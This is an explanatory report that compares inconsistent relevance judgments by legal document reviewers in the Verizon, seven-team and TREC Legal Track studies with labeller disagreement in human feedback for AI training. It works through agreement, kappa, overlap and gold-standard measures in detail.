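# What disagreement among legal document reviewers shows about human feedback for AI

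## What is legal document review, and why compare it with feedback for AI?

Legal document review means reading through a collection of documents, mostly emails and office files, and deciding which ones one side in a lawsuit or government investigation must hand over to the other. Lawyers call this stage of a case *discovery*. One side sends a written request describing what it wants, and the other side searches its documents for everything that fits. A document that fits is called *responsive*, the legal term for what search engineers call relevant.

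A large legal case can involve millions of documents, far more than the lawyers in charge could read, so they have other people read them. That gave courts and researchers a reason to ask how often different readers make the same decisions, and in several studies lawyers, law students and software have judged the same documents. AI developers also need more judgments than they can make themselves, so their companies pay people to judge what a model writes and train the model on those judgments.

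### Who decides what a party hands over

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the duty to hand over documents is broad. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets each side obtain anything that bears on a claim or defense, as long as the effort is proportionate to what is at stake. Privileged documents, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client, are an exception and often get a separate review. The duty is narrower in England and Wales, where a document has to matter to the case, for instance by helping or harming one side, according to *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013).

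American lawyers word their document requests to catch as much as possible, and a single fragment that bears on a contested issue makes the whole document relevant, according to Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*. The TREC Legal Track, a series of legal search experiments that ran from 2006 to 2011 under the US standards institute NIST, included a request for every document relating to plans or efforts to alter, destroy, retain or shred documents. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, describes the five-page guide that a senior lawyer wrote for this request. One of the guide's examples of responsive text is a question about whether anyone had looked at a document storage facility near Sacramento. A reader who had only the request could easily have judged that text not responsive.

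Under Rule 26, an attorney normally signs each response to a request, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. A court must impose a sanction if the certification violates the rule without substantial justification. Oard and colleagues note that courts have never required perfection, but there are risks in producing either too few documents or too many. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) point to a companion rule that treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond. Courts can also penalize a party for handing over too many documents that don't match the request.

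The signer does not read most of the documents. In the tobacco racketeering case that the US Justice Department filed in 1999, searches of 18 million White House emails turned up 200,000 that might be responsive. Oard and colleagues report that 25 people then spent six months reading them one by one, an average of 8,000 messages each, many with attachments. In a review like this, junior reviewers work under a senior lawyer, whose reading of the request is authoritative. In the TREC experiments, the person in this role is called the topic authority. Webber concludes that a reviewer who departs from the senior lawyer's reading has made an error, not merely expressed another opinion.

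The readers today are often contract reviewers, lawyers whom a review company hires to code documents on a case that others direct. Mark Lichtenfeld, who has done this work for ten years, describes it in Nevada Lawyer (2025). The case lawyers write a protocol, explain it to the whole team on a video call, and help prepare a coding panel, the on-screen form with choices such as relevant, privileged or confidential. Reviewers can send the case lawyers questions through a query log. They often know little about the subject. On a case about building a nuclear power plant, nobody on the team understood the specialized material. A typical target is 50 documents an hour, or 72 seconds each.

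Several of his complaints help explain why reviewers disagree. Some coding panels have 30 or more choices, and some protocols change within the first week. Case lawyers stop answering the query log, or different lawyers answer the same question differently, so reviewers code near-identical documents in different ways. This is one practitioner's account, with no counts of how often these problems occur, but they can all arise even when reviewers are careful. Missing context also causes problems. Oard and Webber imagine an email that says only "sure — let's do it!", which might be a reply to a proposal of murder, malfeasance or lunch.

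Reviewers no longer have to read every document. In technology-assisted review (TAR), they judge some of the documents, and software uses those judgments to rank or classify the rest. A reviewer's mistakes can therefore affect documents that nobody has read.

### The chain behind AI feedback

A language model learns first from a huge body of text and then from judgments of its output. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual method for the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Labellers rank alternative answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If several labellers ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a separate reward model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to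 make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of rankings.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the standard formula that connects labels to scores. Write r₁ and r₀ for the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a labeller prefers the first is then

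P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will win half the time. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include labellers' reasons, so a vote against the majority counts the same whether it was a careless click or a considered view.

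The developer's intent is at the top of this chain. OpenAI has put much of its intent into a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document includes rubrics for grey areas and short examples, usually on hard prompts near the line between an acceptable answer and a violation. The company compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it out.

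Labellers also work from instructions. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), developers usually screen candidates on how well they understand the guidelines and how closely their ratings agree with the development team's, and labellers then have substantial discretion. Coyne argues that developers should give priority to people with special knowledge when a judgment requires it.

Labels can also go into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a key for scoring the answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built from its Model Spec, with 596 prompts and a short rubric for each. People labelled sample responses as compliant or noncompliant, and the team checked whether each rubric led to the same verdict. When it did not, someone checked whether the rubric, the automated grader's interpretation of it, or the human label was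 at fault. The grader scores responses from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Legal reviewers have a similar cutoff, usually unstated, called a *threshold*, which is how strong the evidence must be before they call a document responsive.

Buyl and colleagues compare labellers to judges, who also apply general principles to situations that nobody foresaw. Document reviewers seem like a closer match. Judges make high-stakes decisions within a system of precedent that allows for later correction, while reviewers and labellers quickly make very large numbers of small decisions and often record only a code or a ranking.

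How closely legal review resembles feedback for AI depends on what the labels are for. Sometimes labellers stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. Coyne quotes the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a 2022 model, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". A contract reviewer working under a senior lawyer is in much the same position. Other projects use labels as evidence of a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or of what a community finds offensive. Coyne also describes projects in which labellers have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. Contract reviewers are not asked to represent the public. A developer who wants to know the public's views should expect divided labels if the public is divided. Legal review is therefore a better guide to feedback that has a definite target than to feedback meant to record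 a range of opinion.

With such a target, we can ask what there is to learn from the labels when delegated judges disagree. The first difficulty is that common measures of disagreement give very different impressions of the same labels.

### Measuring agreement

Take an invented example in which reviewers A and B each read the same 1,000 documents.

| | B: responsive | B: not responsive | Total |
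|---|---|---|---|
| A: responsive | 50 (*a*) | 50 (*b*) | 100 |
| A: not responsive | 50 (*c*) | 850 (*d*) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 (*N*) |

Four measures are in common use:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Overlap | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 50 / 150 = 33% |
| Positive agreement | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 100 / 200 = 50% |
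| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 |

Raw agreement is the share of all documents on which the two reviewers give the same answer. Overlap is the number of documents that both call responsive divided by the number that at least one calls responsive, so it leaves out documents that neither calls responsive. Positive agreement equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), and is higher than overlap unless both are 0 or 1. Researchers report both overlap and positive agreement, so readers have to check which one a study uses.

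Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Each reviewer calls 10% of the documents responsive. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "responsive" on 1% of the documents (0.1 × 0.1) and "not responsive" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% in total. They actually agree on 90%, which is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 8/18, or about 0.44.

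The 90% agreement looks good mainly because so few of the documents are responsive. A third reviewer, C, who marked every document "not responsive" without reading any would agree with A on 900 of the 1,000 documents, the same 90% as B, who read them. The overlap between A and C would be zero, and so would their kappa.

The technical term for the share of items that are responsive is *prevalence*, and it can change without anyone reading differently. Oard and Webber observe that the number of plainly irrelevant documents often depends on how selective somebody was when gathering the collection. Suppose A and B make exactly the same decisions about the 150 documents that at least one of them wants, and only the number of documents that both reject varies:

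| Documents in the collection | Both say "not responsive" | Raw agreement | Kappa | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 60% | 0.17 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 90% | 0.44 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 9,850 | 99% | 0.49 | 33% |

Adding 9,000 lunch menus that both reviewers mark irrelevant to a set of 1,000 documents would raise raw agreement from 90% to 99%. When few documents are relevant, kappa changes less than raw agreement does, but it still changes, so kappas from collections with very different shares of relevant documents are not strictly comparable. Kappa also doesn't correct for a topic's difficulty, or for a sample that depends on one of the reviewers' own answers.

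When labellers giving feedback for AI choose between two answers shown in random order, neither choice is rare and chance agreement is about 50%. Agreement on 72% of these choices then gives a kappa of 0.44, the same as A and B reached with 90% agreement.

A pass mark for labellers has the same weakness. Coyne reports that the InstructGPT team used a "soft" rejection for labellers who agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time. How hard it is to reach 75% depends on the test items. If 80% of them had the same right answer, a candidate who always gave that answer would pass.

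### Measuring accuracy

So far A and B have had equal standing. Often one set of answers counts as correct, perhaps because the senior lawyer supplied it, or because somebody with more authority settled the disputed documents, a step known as adjudication. That set is the *gold standard*, and three further measures score a reviewer or a piece of software against it:

- Recall = responsive documents found / all responsive documents
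- Precision = responsive documents found / all documents marked responsive
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of responsive documents that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the documents the reviewer marks responsive that actually are. A reviewer can easily score well on one alone. If A's answers are the gold standard, a reviewer who marks all 1,000 documents responsive has perfect recall but 10% precision. That reviewer's F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 18%, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. In a less extreme example from Grossman and Cormack, recall of 40% and precision of 60% give an F1 of 48%.

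If reviewer A's judgments are the gold standard, reviewer B found 50 of the 100 responsive documents and marked 100 documents as responsive, so B's recall, precision and F1 are all 50%. F1 always equals positive agreement, which was also 50%. One reviewer's recall is the other's precision, so F1 is the same whichever reviewer supplies the gold standard, and a low F1 cannot show which of them was wrong. Oard and Webber point out that agreement between human reviewers therefore sets an approximate upper limit on the F1 that anyone can measure.

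These figures also don't show why A and B disagreed on 100 documents. One of them may have been careless, the request may allow two readings, or they may have different thresholds for calling a document responsive. If A instead called 150 documents responsive and B called 50, all of them among A's 150, raw agreement would still be 90%, overlap 33% and positive agreement 50%, and kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46. But B would then simply be stricter than A, and one instruction about borderline documents might remove most of the disagreement. In the original example, each reviewer picked out 50 documents that the other passed over, which a difference in threshold alone could not produce.

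## How often do reviewers of the same documents agree?

Reviewers on a real case agreed less often than the invented A and B. The US Justice Department was examining Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telephone company, under antitrust law and asked Verizon for documents. Verizon collected 2.3 million of them from 83 employees and had 1.6 million left to review after removing duplicates. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009) report in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* that 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing these, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

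About two years later, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 documents and had two teams judge all of them again. Each team consisted of five professional reviewers who had experience with the subject matter, and both teams worked for the same review company. Neither knew what the original attorneys had decided. Their answers compare as follows:

| | Team B: responsive | Team B: not responsive | Total |
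|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: responsive | 580 | 629 | 1,209 |
| Team A: not responsive | 858 | 2,933 | 3,791 |
| Total | 1,438 | 3,562 | 5,000 |

The measures from the previous section can be worked out directly from these counts:

- Raw agreement = (580 + 2,933) / 5,000 = 70%
- Overlap = 580 / (580 + 629 + 858) = 28%
- Kappa = (0.703 − 0.610) / (1 − 0.610) = 0.24

Team B agreed with only 48% of Team A's decisions to call a document responsive, and Team A agreed with only 40% of Team B's. This was not because one team was much stricter. Team A called 24.2% of the sample responsive and Team B called 28.8%, so they could have agreed on as many as 95% of the documents.

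The original attorneys had been far more selective, calling only 9.8% of the same documents responsive. Comparing all three reviews gives a confusing picture:

| Pair | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A and Team B | 70% | 28% | 0.24 |
| Original attorneys and Team A | 76% | 16% | 0.16 |
| Original attorneys and Team B | 72% | 16% | 0.15 |

By raw agreement, each team was closer to the original attorneys than to the other team, but by overlap and kappa, the two teams were closer to each other. Someone who rejected all 5,000 documents unread, like the invented reviewer C, would have agreed with the original attorneys on 90% of them, so agreement rates of 76% and 72% are very weak evidence that the reviewers picked out the same responsive documents.

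The reviewers mostly disagreed about which documents were responsive. Of the 488 documents that the original attorneys called responsive, both later teams accepted only 152 and both rejected 139. Both teams also called 428 documents responsive that the original attorneys had coded as not responsive.

It's hard to know why the later teams marked so many more documents. Two years had passed, the reviewers were different people, and their answers were going to a research project rather than the Justice Department. Any of these could have mattered, and the counts don't show which did. They also don't show who was right, although a senior Verizon lawyer later ruled on the 1,487 documents that Teams A and B disagreed about.

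### Seven teams with the same training

Giving reviewers the same briefing may not be enough to make them agree. *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) describes a company that was choosing a review vendor. It gave the same documents and briefing to five vendors and to its outside law firm, whose answers were supposed to serve as the standard. The results were inconclusive, so the company brought in a second law firm's coding. It decided that neither firm's answers were accurate enough to be a gold standard, and the trial ended without a winner.

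Each of the seven teams had six to 17 attorneys. The first law firm and the company gave every team about three hours of training on the case, a review protocol and a coding manual. Each reviewer also had a binder with the formal complaint and a list of acronyms. The teams coded each email and its attachments together as a *family*, and one responsive item made the whole family responsive. Barnett and Godjevac removed families with technical problems or inconsistent codes, which left 12,130.

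Despite the shared training, the strictest team called 23% of the families responsive and the most inclusive team called 54% responsive. All seven teams gave the same answer on 43% of families, and most of those answers were "not responsive" (34% of all families, compared with about 9% for "responsive").

The seven teams called different shares of the families responsive, which limits how often all seven could have agreed. The strictest team called only 23.1% responsive, so all seven could have agreed on "responsive" for at most that share. The most inclusive team called only 45.8% not responsive, so all seven could have agreed on "not responsive" for at most that share. Adding these limits shows that the teams could have been unanimous on at most 68.9% of the families.

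If the teams had differed only in their thresholds, they would have reached that ceiling. They fell 26 points short of it, so they must also have disagreed about which families were more responsive than others.

The number of teams that called each family responsive gives a fuller picture:

| Teams saying "responsive" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 4,170 | 1,243 | 991 | 1,038 | 1,257 | 1,129 | 1,239 | 1,063 |

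The number of families is highest at zero responsive votes and nearly the same at each count from one to seven. If most families were clear cases with an occasional slip, there would be a second peak near seven. Taking the majority answer, as some AI developers do with their labellers, would make 4,688 families responsive, more than a quarter of them by four votes to three.

Unanimity becomes harder to reach with every team added. If the seven teams had assigned their labels at random, each at its own response rate, they would have been unanimous on only about 3% of families. The three Verizon reviews were unanimous on 59% of the sample, but this doesn't mean that they were more consistent than the seven teams, because there were fewer of them and most of the documents were ones that none of them marked responsive. Agreement between pairs is easier to compare across studies.

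### When 75% agreement means different things

On average, any two of the seven teams agreed on 75% of families. Agreement ranged from 66%, between the strictest and the most inclusive team, to 85%, between the two most inclusive. Barnett and Godjevac point out that their average is close to the 76% and 72% from the Verizon study and conclude that their results replicate it.

The seven teams had much higher overlap and kappa than the Verizon reviewers, even where raw agreement was about the same. The original Verizon attorneys and Team A agreed on 76% of documents, with an overlap of 16% and a kappa of 0.16. Two of the seven teams agreed on 75% of families, with an overlap of 55% and a kappa of 0.52. Across all 21 pairs of teams, the published figures imply an average overlap of about 50% and an average kappa of about 0.47, roughly twice the values for Verizon's Teams A and B.

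Even so, some pairs did poorly. Kappa ranged from about 0.27 to 0.70. (The published table gives 0.41 for the lowest pair, but that number seems to repeat the entry for another pair, and the two teams' response rates and raw agreement work out to 0.27.)

Barnett and Godjevac were puzzled that an older study had found much less agreement than theirs, between 42% and 49%. Most of the gap arises because the two studies define "overlap" differently. Barnett and Godjevac use it to mean raw agreement, while the older study uses it as this report does. Their average of 75% becomes about 50% on the older study's measure.

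The older study, Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), used professional search assessors and came out of general search experiments at NIST, not lawsuits. According to Grossman and Cormack, three assessors judged the same 13,435 documents, covering 49 search topics, and the primary assessor for each topic had also written that topic. The overlaps for the three pairs of assessors were 42.1%, 42.6% and 49.4%, among the highest anyone had reported for human judges.

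Grossman and Cormack write that many lawyers doubted whether such findings applied to them. These lawyers assumed that a legal request is more precise than an ordinary search topic, and that lawyers are better judges of relevance. The results from the Verizon teams and the seven-team trial give little support to either assumption. Lawyers working on real requests agreed about as much as Voorhees's assessors in one study and considerably less in the other.

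Judgments that overlap by less than 50% can still be useful for comparing search systems. Voorhees (1998) ranked systems using one set of judgments, ranked them again using another, and found very high correlations between the rankings. Disagreement is a bigger problem for a party to a lawsuit, which has to decide whether to hand over each document.

### How the choice of documents changes the result

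Researchers measuring agreement often avoid a purely random sample, because it might contain hardly any relevant documents. They instead pick a sample with a higher proportion of relevant documents, which makes overlap look higher. Oard and Webber put average positive agreement in Voorhees's experiment at 0.58 on the sample that all the assessors judged, but at 0.45 when extrapolated to the larger pool the sample came from.

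The first year of the TREC Legal Track shows how this happens, because *TREC-2006 Legal Track Overview*, by Baron, Lewis and Oard, gives the counts for every request. In 2006, 35 volunteers, including lawyers, law students and paralegals, judged documents from tobacco companies against 40 mock requests, which TREC calls topics. A different volunteer then judged 50 documents from each topic without seeing the earlier answers. The first reviewer had normally called 25 of these relevant and 25 not relevant.

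On these samples, the two reviewers agreed 76.5% of the time on average, with an average kappa of 0.49. The first reviewers had called about 41% of the sampled documents relevant, compared with about 14% of all the documents they judged. When Baron and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set, average raw agreement rose to 85%, but average kappa fell to 0.40. Overlap, calculated by adding up the published counts for all 40 topics, falls from 50% to 34%.

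On Topic 39, for example, the first reviewer marked only 18 of 887 documents relevant. The second reviewer read those 18 and a sample of 32 from the 869 that the first had rejected, and marked 15 of the 18 and four of the 32 relevant. Those four represent about 109 documents in the full set, so the second reviewer would have marked about 124 of the 887 relevant, of which the first had chosen only 15. Kappa is 0.18 for the full set, far below the 0.70 for the 50 documents that the second reviewer read, while raw agreement is slightly higher, at 87% rather than 86%.

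The estimate of 109 rests on four documents, so it could easily be far off. The averages over 40 topics are more reliable, but kappa varied widely between topics, from just below zero to 1 on the sampled documents. Two topics had a kappa of exactly 1, but the reviewers had found only one relevant document for one of these and four for the other. The agreement on topic 51 is more impressive, because the reviewers agreed on 48 of 50 documents, half of which the first reviewer had called relevant.

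At the other extreme, two reviewers disagreed widely about a request for documents containing warnings used in the United States between 1962 and 1999. The request came with a mock complaint about faulty medical devices. The first reviewer took it to mean warnings about medical devices and found nothing relevant in the tobacco companies' files. The second reviewer called 32 of the 50 sampled documents relevant.

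In 2008, the track's organizers repeated the exercise with topics from the two previous years. Oard, Hedin and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* that most of that year's reviewers were law students, who volunteered from at least 17 institutions and reviewed about 21.5 documents an hour. For each repeated topic, the new reviewers judged ten documents that an earlier reviewer had called relevant and ten that had been called not relevant. According to OrcaTec's *TREC Legal Track 2008* (2009), a blog post from Roitblat's company, they called 58% of the first group and 18% of the second relevant. Overall, they agreed with the earlier reviewers 71.3% of the time.

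These percentages imply an overlap of about 49%, since for every 100 documents of each kind, both reviewers would choose 58 and at least one would choose 118. A real collection isn't split evenly between the two kinds. Suppose it contains 100,000 documents, and a first reviewer calls 10,000 of them responsive. At the 2008 rates, a second reviewer would accept 5,800 of those and add 16,200 from the other 90,000. Overlap would be 22% and kappa about 0.26, not far from the figures for Verizon's Teams A and B.

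This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the rejected documents in the TREC samples included many that a search system had ranked highly, and these are harder to dismiss than the average email. But it suggests that the Verizon reviewers need not have been unusually careless, because when nearly all the documents are irrelevant, even a small rate of disagreement about them can affect the result more than everything else.

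### Time, training and teams

The studies also differ in who judged the documents and how many requests they covered. The TREC figures here are for the samples, before any reweighting.

| Comparison | Judges | Requests | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, Teams A and B | Teams of 5 | One investigation | 28% | 0.24 |
| Seven-team trial, average pair | Teams of 6 to 17 | One case | 50% | 0.47 |
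| Voorhees | Individuals | 49 topics | 42–49% | 0.48 |
| TREC 2006 | Individuals | 40 topics | 50% | 0.49 |
| TREC 2008 | Individuals | Topics from 2006 and 2007 | 49% | About 0.4 |

There is only weak evidence that a long gap between reviews lowers agreement, even though people forget what a case was about and standards drift. The second reviewers in 2006 started after the first round ended that September, and they accepted 58% of the documents that the first reviewers had called relevant. In 2008, a year or two after the original judgments, the figure was again 58%. Both samples were small, and different people did the judging each time, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But Verizon's Teams A and B both worked in the later re-review, so the two-year gap can't explain why their overlap was only 28%.

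The effect of shared training is harder to assess. The seven teams, which had three hours of instruction and a common manual, agreed with each other more than Verizon's Teams A and B did. The training may explain this, but the seven teams also had more responsive material to work with, partly because a single responsive attachment made a whole family responsive. The trial had no untrained team for comparison. Even with this training, which is more than many reviewers get, one team called more than twice as many families responsive as another.

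In the seven-team trial, reviewers took batches of about 100 documents at a time, and each team then ran its usual quality checks. Each document family probably had one main reader per team, rather than several people who discussed it and reached a joint view. If so, comparing two teams largely means comparing many pairs of individuals, with strict and lenient reviewers mixed together. It cannot show how well two members of the same team would have agreed. In the 2006 exercise, by contrast, each topic's kappa comes from one pair of people, which is one reason the results vary so much.

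The number of requests a study covers may matter most. Oard and Webber compared several studies and found that agreement depended more on the topic than on which two people were judging. The standard deviation of kappa was typically about 0.23 to 0.29 across topics in the studies with many topics, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 in the studies that mainly compared different assessors. They estimated an average kappa of around 0.4 and an average positive agreement of around 0.5, which corresponds to an overlap of about a third, but they warn that the studies are too different for direct comparison.

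The Verizon study and the seven-team trial each cover a single matter. The 70% agreement between Teams A and B, measured on 5,000 documents, is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, but only for those two teams and that one request. Another request could easily have produced a very different number.

Roitblat worked for OrcaTec, and Barnett and Godjevac worked for Autonomy. Both companies were in the legal search business, and both papers argue for greater use of software, which is a reason to be careful with the papers' conclusions about what lawyers should do. The agreement figures are less of a concern because both papers include enough of the underlying counts for anyone to recalculate them.

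## Who decides which answer is correct?

Agreement rates can't show which reviewer is right, so somebody has to supply the correct answer. In 2008 and 2009, the TREC Legal Track gave one lawyer this job for each document request, and teams could appeal to that lawyer if they thought a reviewer had made a mistake.

### How TREC settled disputed answers

The experiment, called the interactive task, imitated a real case. The organizers wrote a mock complaint with several document requests, and teams from universities and legal technology companies searched a large collection for everything that fit a request. In 2008 they searched 6.9 million documents from tobacco companies, and in 2009 they searched 569,034 emails, with attachments, from the failed energy company Enron. The 2008 overview by Oard and colleagues and its successor, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* by Hedin, Tomlinson and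 colleagues (2009), describe the same basic procedure:

1. A senior lawyer, the topic authority, decided what the request covered. This depended partly on legal strategy, because a broad reading makes it less likely that the other side will complain of missing documents, while a narrow one hands over less.
2. Each team could question the authority for up to ten hours, then submitted a list of every document it considered responsive.
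3. The organizers grouped the documents by which teams had chosen them and drew a random sample from each group. They sampled more heavily from documents that at least one team had chosen.
4. First-pass reviewers coded the sample in batches of about 500 documents. Most were law students in 2008, while in 2009 professional review firms handled three of the seven requests. Their guidelines came largely from the authority's answers to the teams, and they could ask the authority further questions.
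5. The teams saw these codes and could appeal any that they thought were wrong. The authority's ruling was final.
6. If nobody appealed a code, it stood.

The organizers used the final codes to estimate how many responsive documents the whole collection contained and how many each team had found. The 2008 rules allowed an appeal only if a code contradicted specific guidance from the authority or was plainly inconsistent with another code, such as the code on a duplicate document. A team couldn't appeal just because it read the request differently.

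| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3 | 7 |
| First-pass codes | 13,339 | About 47,300 |
| Appeals | 966 (7% of codes) | 2,976 (6% of codes) |
| Reversals | 762 (79% of appeals) | 2,652 (89% of appeals) |

In both years, the authorities reversed just under 6% of all first-pass codes. The rate was low partly because most of the codes were "not responsive", and teams rarely challenged those. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) breaks down the 2009 appeals by original code. Teams appealed 31% of the "responsive" codes and 3% of the others. The authorities reversed 29% of all the "responsive" codes.

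These figures leave out a batch from one confused reviewer. For a request about a type of commodity deal, this person coded 64% of the batch as responsive, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. Many of the documents had nothing to do with the request but might have fit another one, such as the request about football. Hedin and colleagues suspect the reviewer was looking for documents that fit any of the seven requests. The appeals exposed the problem, and the organizers discarded the whole batch rather than burden the authority with so many extra rulings.

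### One request and 950 appeals

In 2008, all but 16 of the appeals concerned a single request, for documents about retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes. The appeals raised the recall of one commercial team, H5, from 43% to 62%. H5 hadn't changed its submission, so the increase came entirely from changes to the gold standard.

The published sample counts show how this happened:

| Estimated responsive documents | Before appeals | After appeals |
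|---|---|---|
| In H5's submission | 389,000 | 491,000 |
| Missed by H5 | 526,000 | 296,000 |
| H5's recall | 43% | 62% |

Most of the drop in the estimate of missed documents came from a net change of 51 codes. The sample contained 1,625 of the 5.7 million documents that no team had chosen, so each sampled document represented about 3,500. First-pass reviewers had coded 111 of the 1,625 as responsive. The appeals reduced that number to 60, which lowered the estimate of documents H5 had missed by about 179,000.

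Teams had an interest in the outcome of their appeals. Before teams appealed, the organizers gave them their preliminary scores and each document's chance of being in the sample, so a team could work out which appeals would help it most. The authority also knew which team had made each appeal. All four teams on this request improved their F1, by 28% to 38%. The organizers also scored the combined results of a set of automatic searches. These results had no team to appeal for them, and their F1 rose by only 6%.

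A team could influence the standard even before the appeals. H5 used 485 of the 650 minutes that the authority spent advising teams on this request, and the guidelines for first-pass reviewers drew on the authority's answers. A lawyer who answers more questions from one team will clarify more of the points that matter to that team. H5 also employed Bruce Hedin, one of the track's organizers, although he took no part in its team's work.

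The rulings may still have been right. H5 had the best F1 before the appeals as well as after, and spending time with the person who defines responsiveness is a sensible way to learn what that person wants. In 2008, the correlation between time spent with the authority and F1 was 0.93, but there were few results and H5's was far ahead of the rest. With more results in 2009, the correlation was 0.42, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The 2009 authorities thought the quality of the conversations mattered more than their length.

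### Codes that nobody challenged

Grossman and Cormack assume that teams mostly agreed with the codes they didn't appeal, which would make about 95% of the first-pass codes accurate. That figure is probably too high. Across the 24 submissions in 2009, teams appealed only about 18% of the codes that conflicted with their own answers, and five submissions led to no appeals. Many of the remaining conflicts were probably the teams' own mistakes, but the authority never reviewed them.

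The organizers considered the scores for one 2009 request, which asked for communications with financial analysts, unreliable for this reason. One of the two teams appealed nothing, and the other appealed only a small share of its conflicts. No submission for this request had an F1 above about 5%, whereas the best F1 on each of the other six was at least 61%.

Across the 2009 submissions, the more of its conflicts a team appealed, the more its F1 tended to improve (correlation 0.86). The appeals may have raised the scores, but Hedin and colleagues point out another possibility. A team that understood the authority well would have submitted better answers to begin with and also known which appeals it could win.

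When responsive documents are rare, a few unchallenged codes can greatly change the estimate of recall. Another 2008 request, about payments to foreign officials, drew only six appeals. After those appeals, the sample included six documents that were coded as responsive but came from the 6.2 million that no search had chosen. Those six represented about 30,000 documents, roughly two-thirds of the estimated total of responsive documents. If all six were first-pass mistakes, the recall of the combined automatic searches would be 100% instead of 35%.

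Six mistakes would not be surprising, since first-pass reviewers had coded 1,242 documents from this group. In their 2010 article, Oard and colleagues warn that wrongly marking even one document in 500 as responsive could inflate the estimate by thousands of documents. They conclude that their method couldn't reliably measure recall for requests with very few responsive documents.

Appeals also could not remove a mistake from the gold standard if the first-pass reviewer and all the teams had made it, because no team had a reason to appeal. OpenAI's checks on its Model Spec benchmark have a similar limitation, because people looked for the source of an error only when the rubric and the human label led to different verdicts.

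### The Verizon disputes

In the Verizon study, a senior lawyer ruled on the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B disagreed, and there were no appeals. The lawyer was Patrick Oot, a Verizon litigator who wrote the paper with Roitblat and Kershaw. He knew the case but hadn't taken part in the original review, and he didn't know how the original attorneys had coded each document.

Oot sided with Team A on 796 documents and with Team B on 691. He called about 375 of these disputed documents responsive, or a quarter of them. Both teams had called another 580 responsive, which brought the adjudicated total to about 955, or 19% of the sample. That is about twice the share the original attorneys had called responsive.

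Team A's score depends heavily on which set of answers counts as correct:

| Gold standard | Team A's recall | Team A's precision | Team A's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attorneys | 49% | 20% | 28% |
| Team B | 40% | 48% | 44% |
| Adjudicated answers | 77% | 61% | 68% |

Much of the rise to 68% comes from how the researchers built the adjudicated set. They counted an answer as correct whenever Teams A and B agreed, which covered 3,513 of the 5,000 documents. If Oot had settled every dispute by flipping a coin, Team A's F1 would have been about 71%, slightly higher than with his actual rulings. The 68% is therefore very weak evidence that Team A was accurate.

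Oot never ruled on the 580 documents that both teams had called responsive, although the original attorneys had rejected 428 of them. He rejected about three-quarters of the documents that only one team had called responsive, so he might have rejected some of the 580 too. He also didn't see the 139 documents that the original attorneys had accepted and both later teams had rejected.

The choice of standard matters just as much for the original attorneys. By the adjudicated answers, they found only 23% of the responsive documents, and 44% of the documents they marked responsive were in fact responsive. Either the attorneys missed most of what they should have found in Verizon's $13.6 million review, or the later teams read the request too broadly. Oot's rulings can't settle which, because he didn't review most of the documents on which the original attorneys and the later teams disagreed.

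Seniority alone doesn't make somebody's answers a good standard. In the seven-team trial, the client declined to use either law firm's coding as the standard. Each firm's coding was the work of a whole team of attorneys, who could be as inconsistent as a vendor's team. A single authority can also be inconsistent. One of the 2009 topic authorities later reconsidered ten of her own difficult rulings and contradicted three.

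### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

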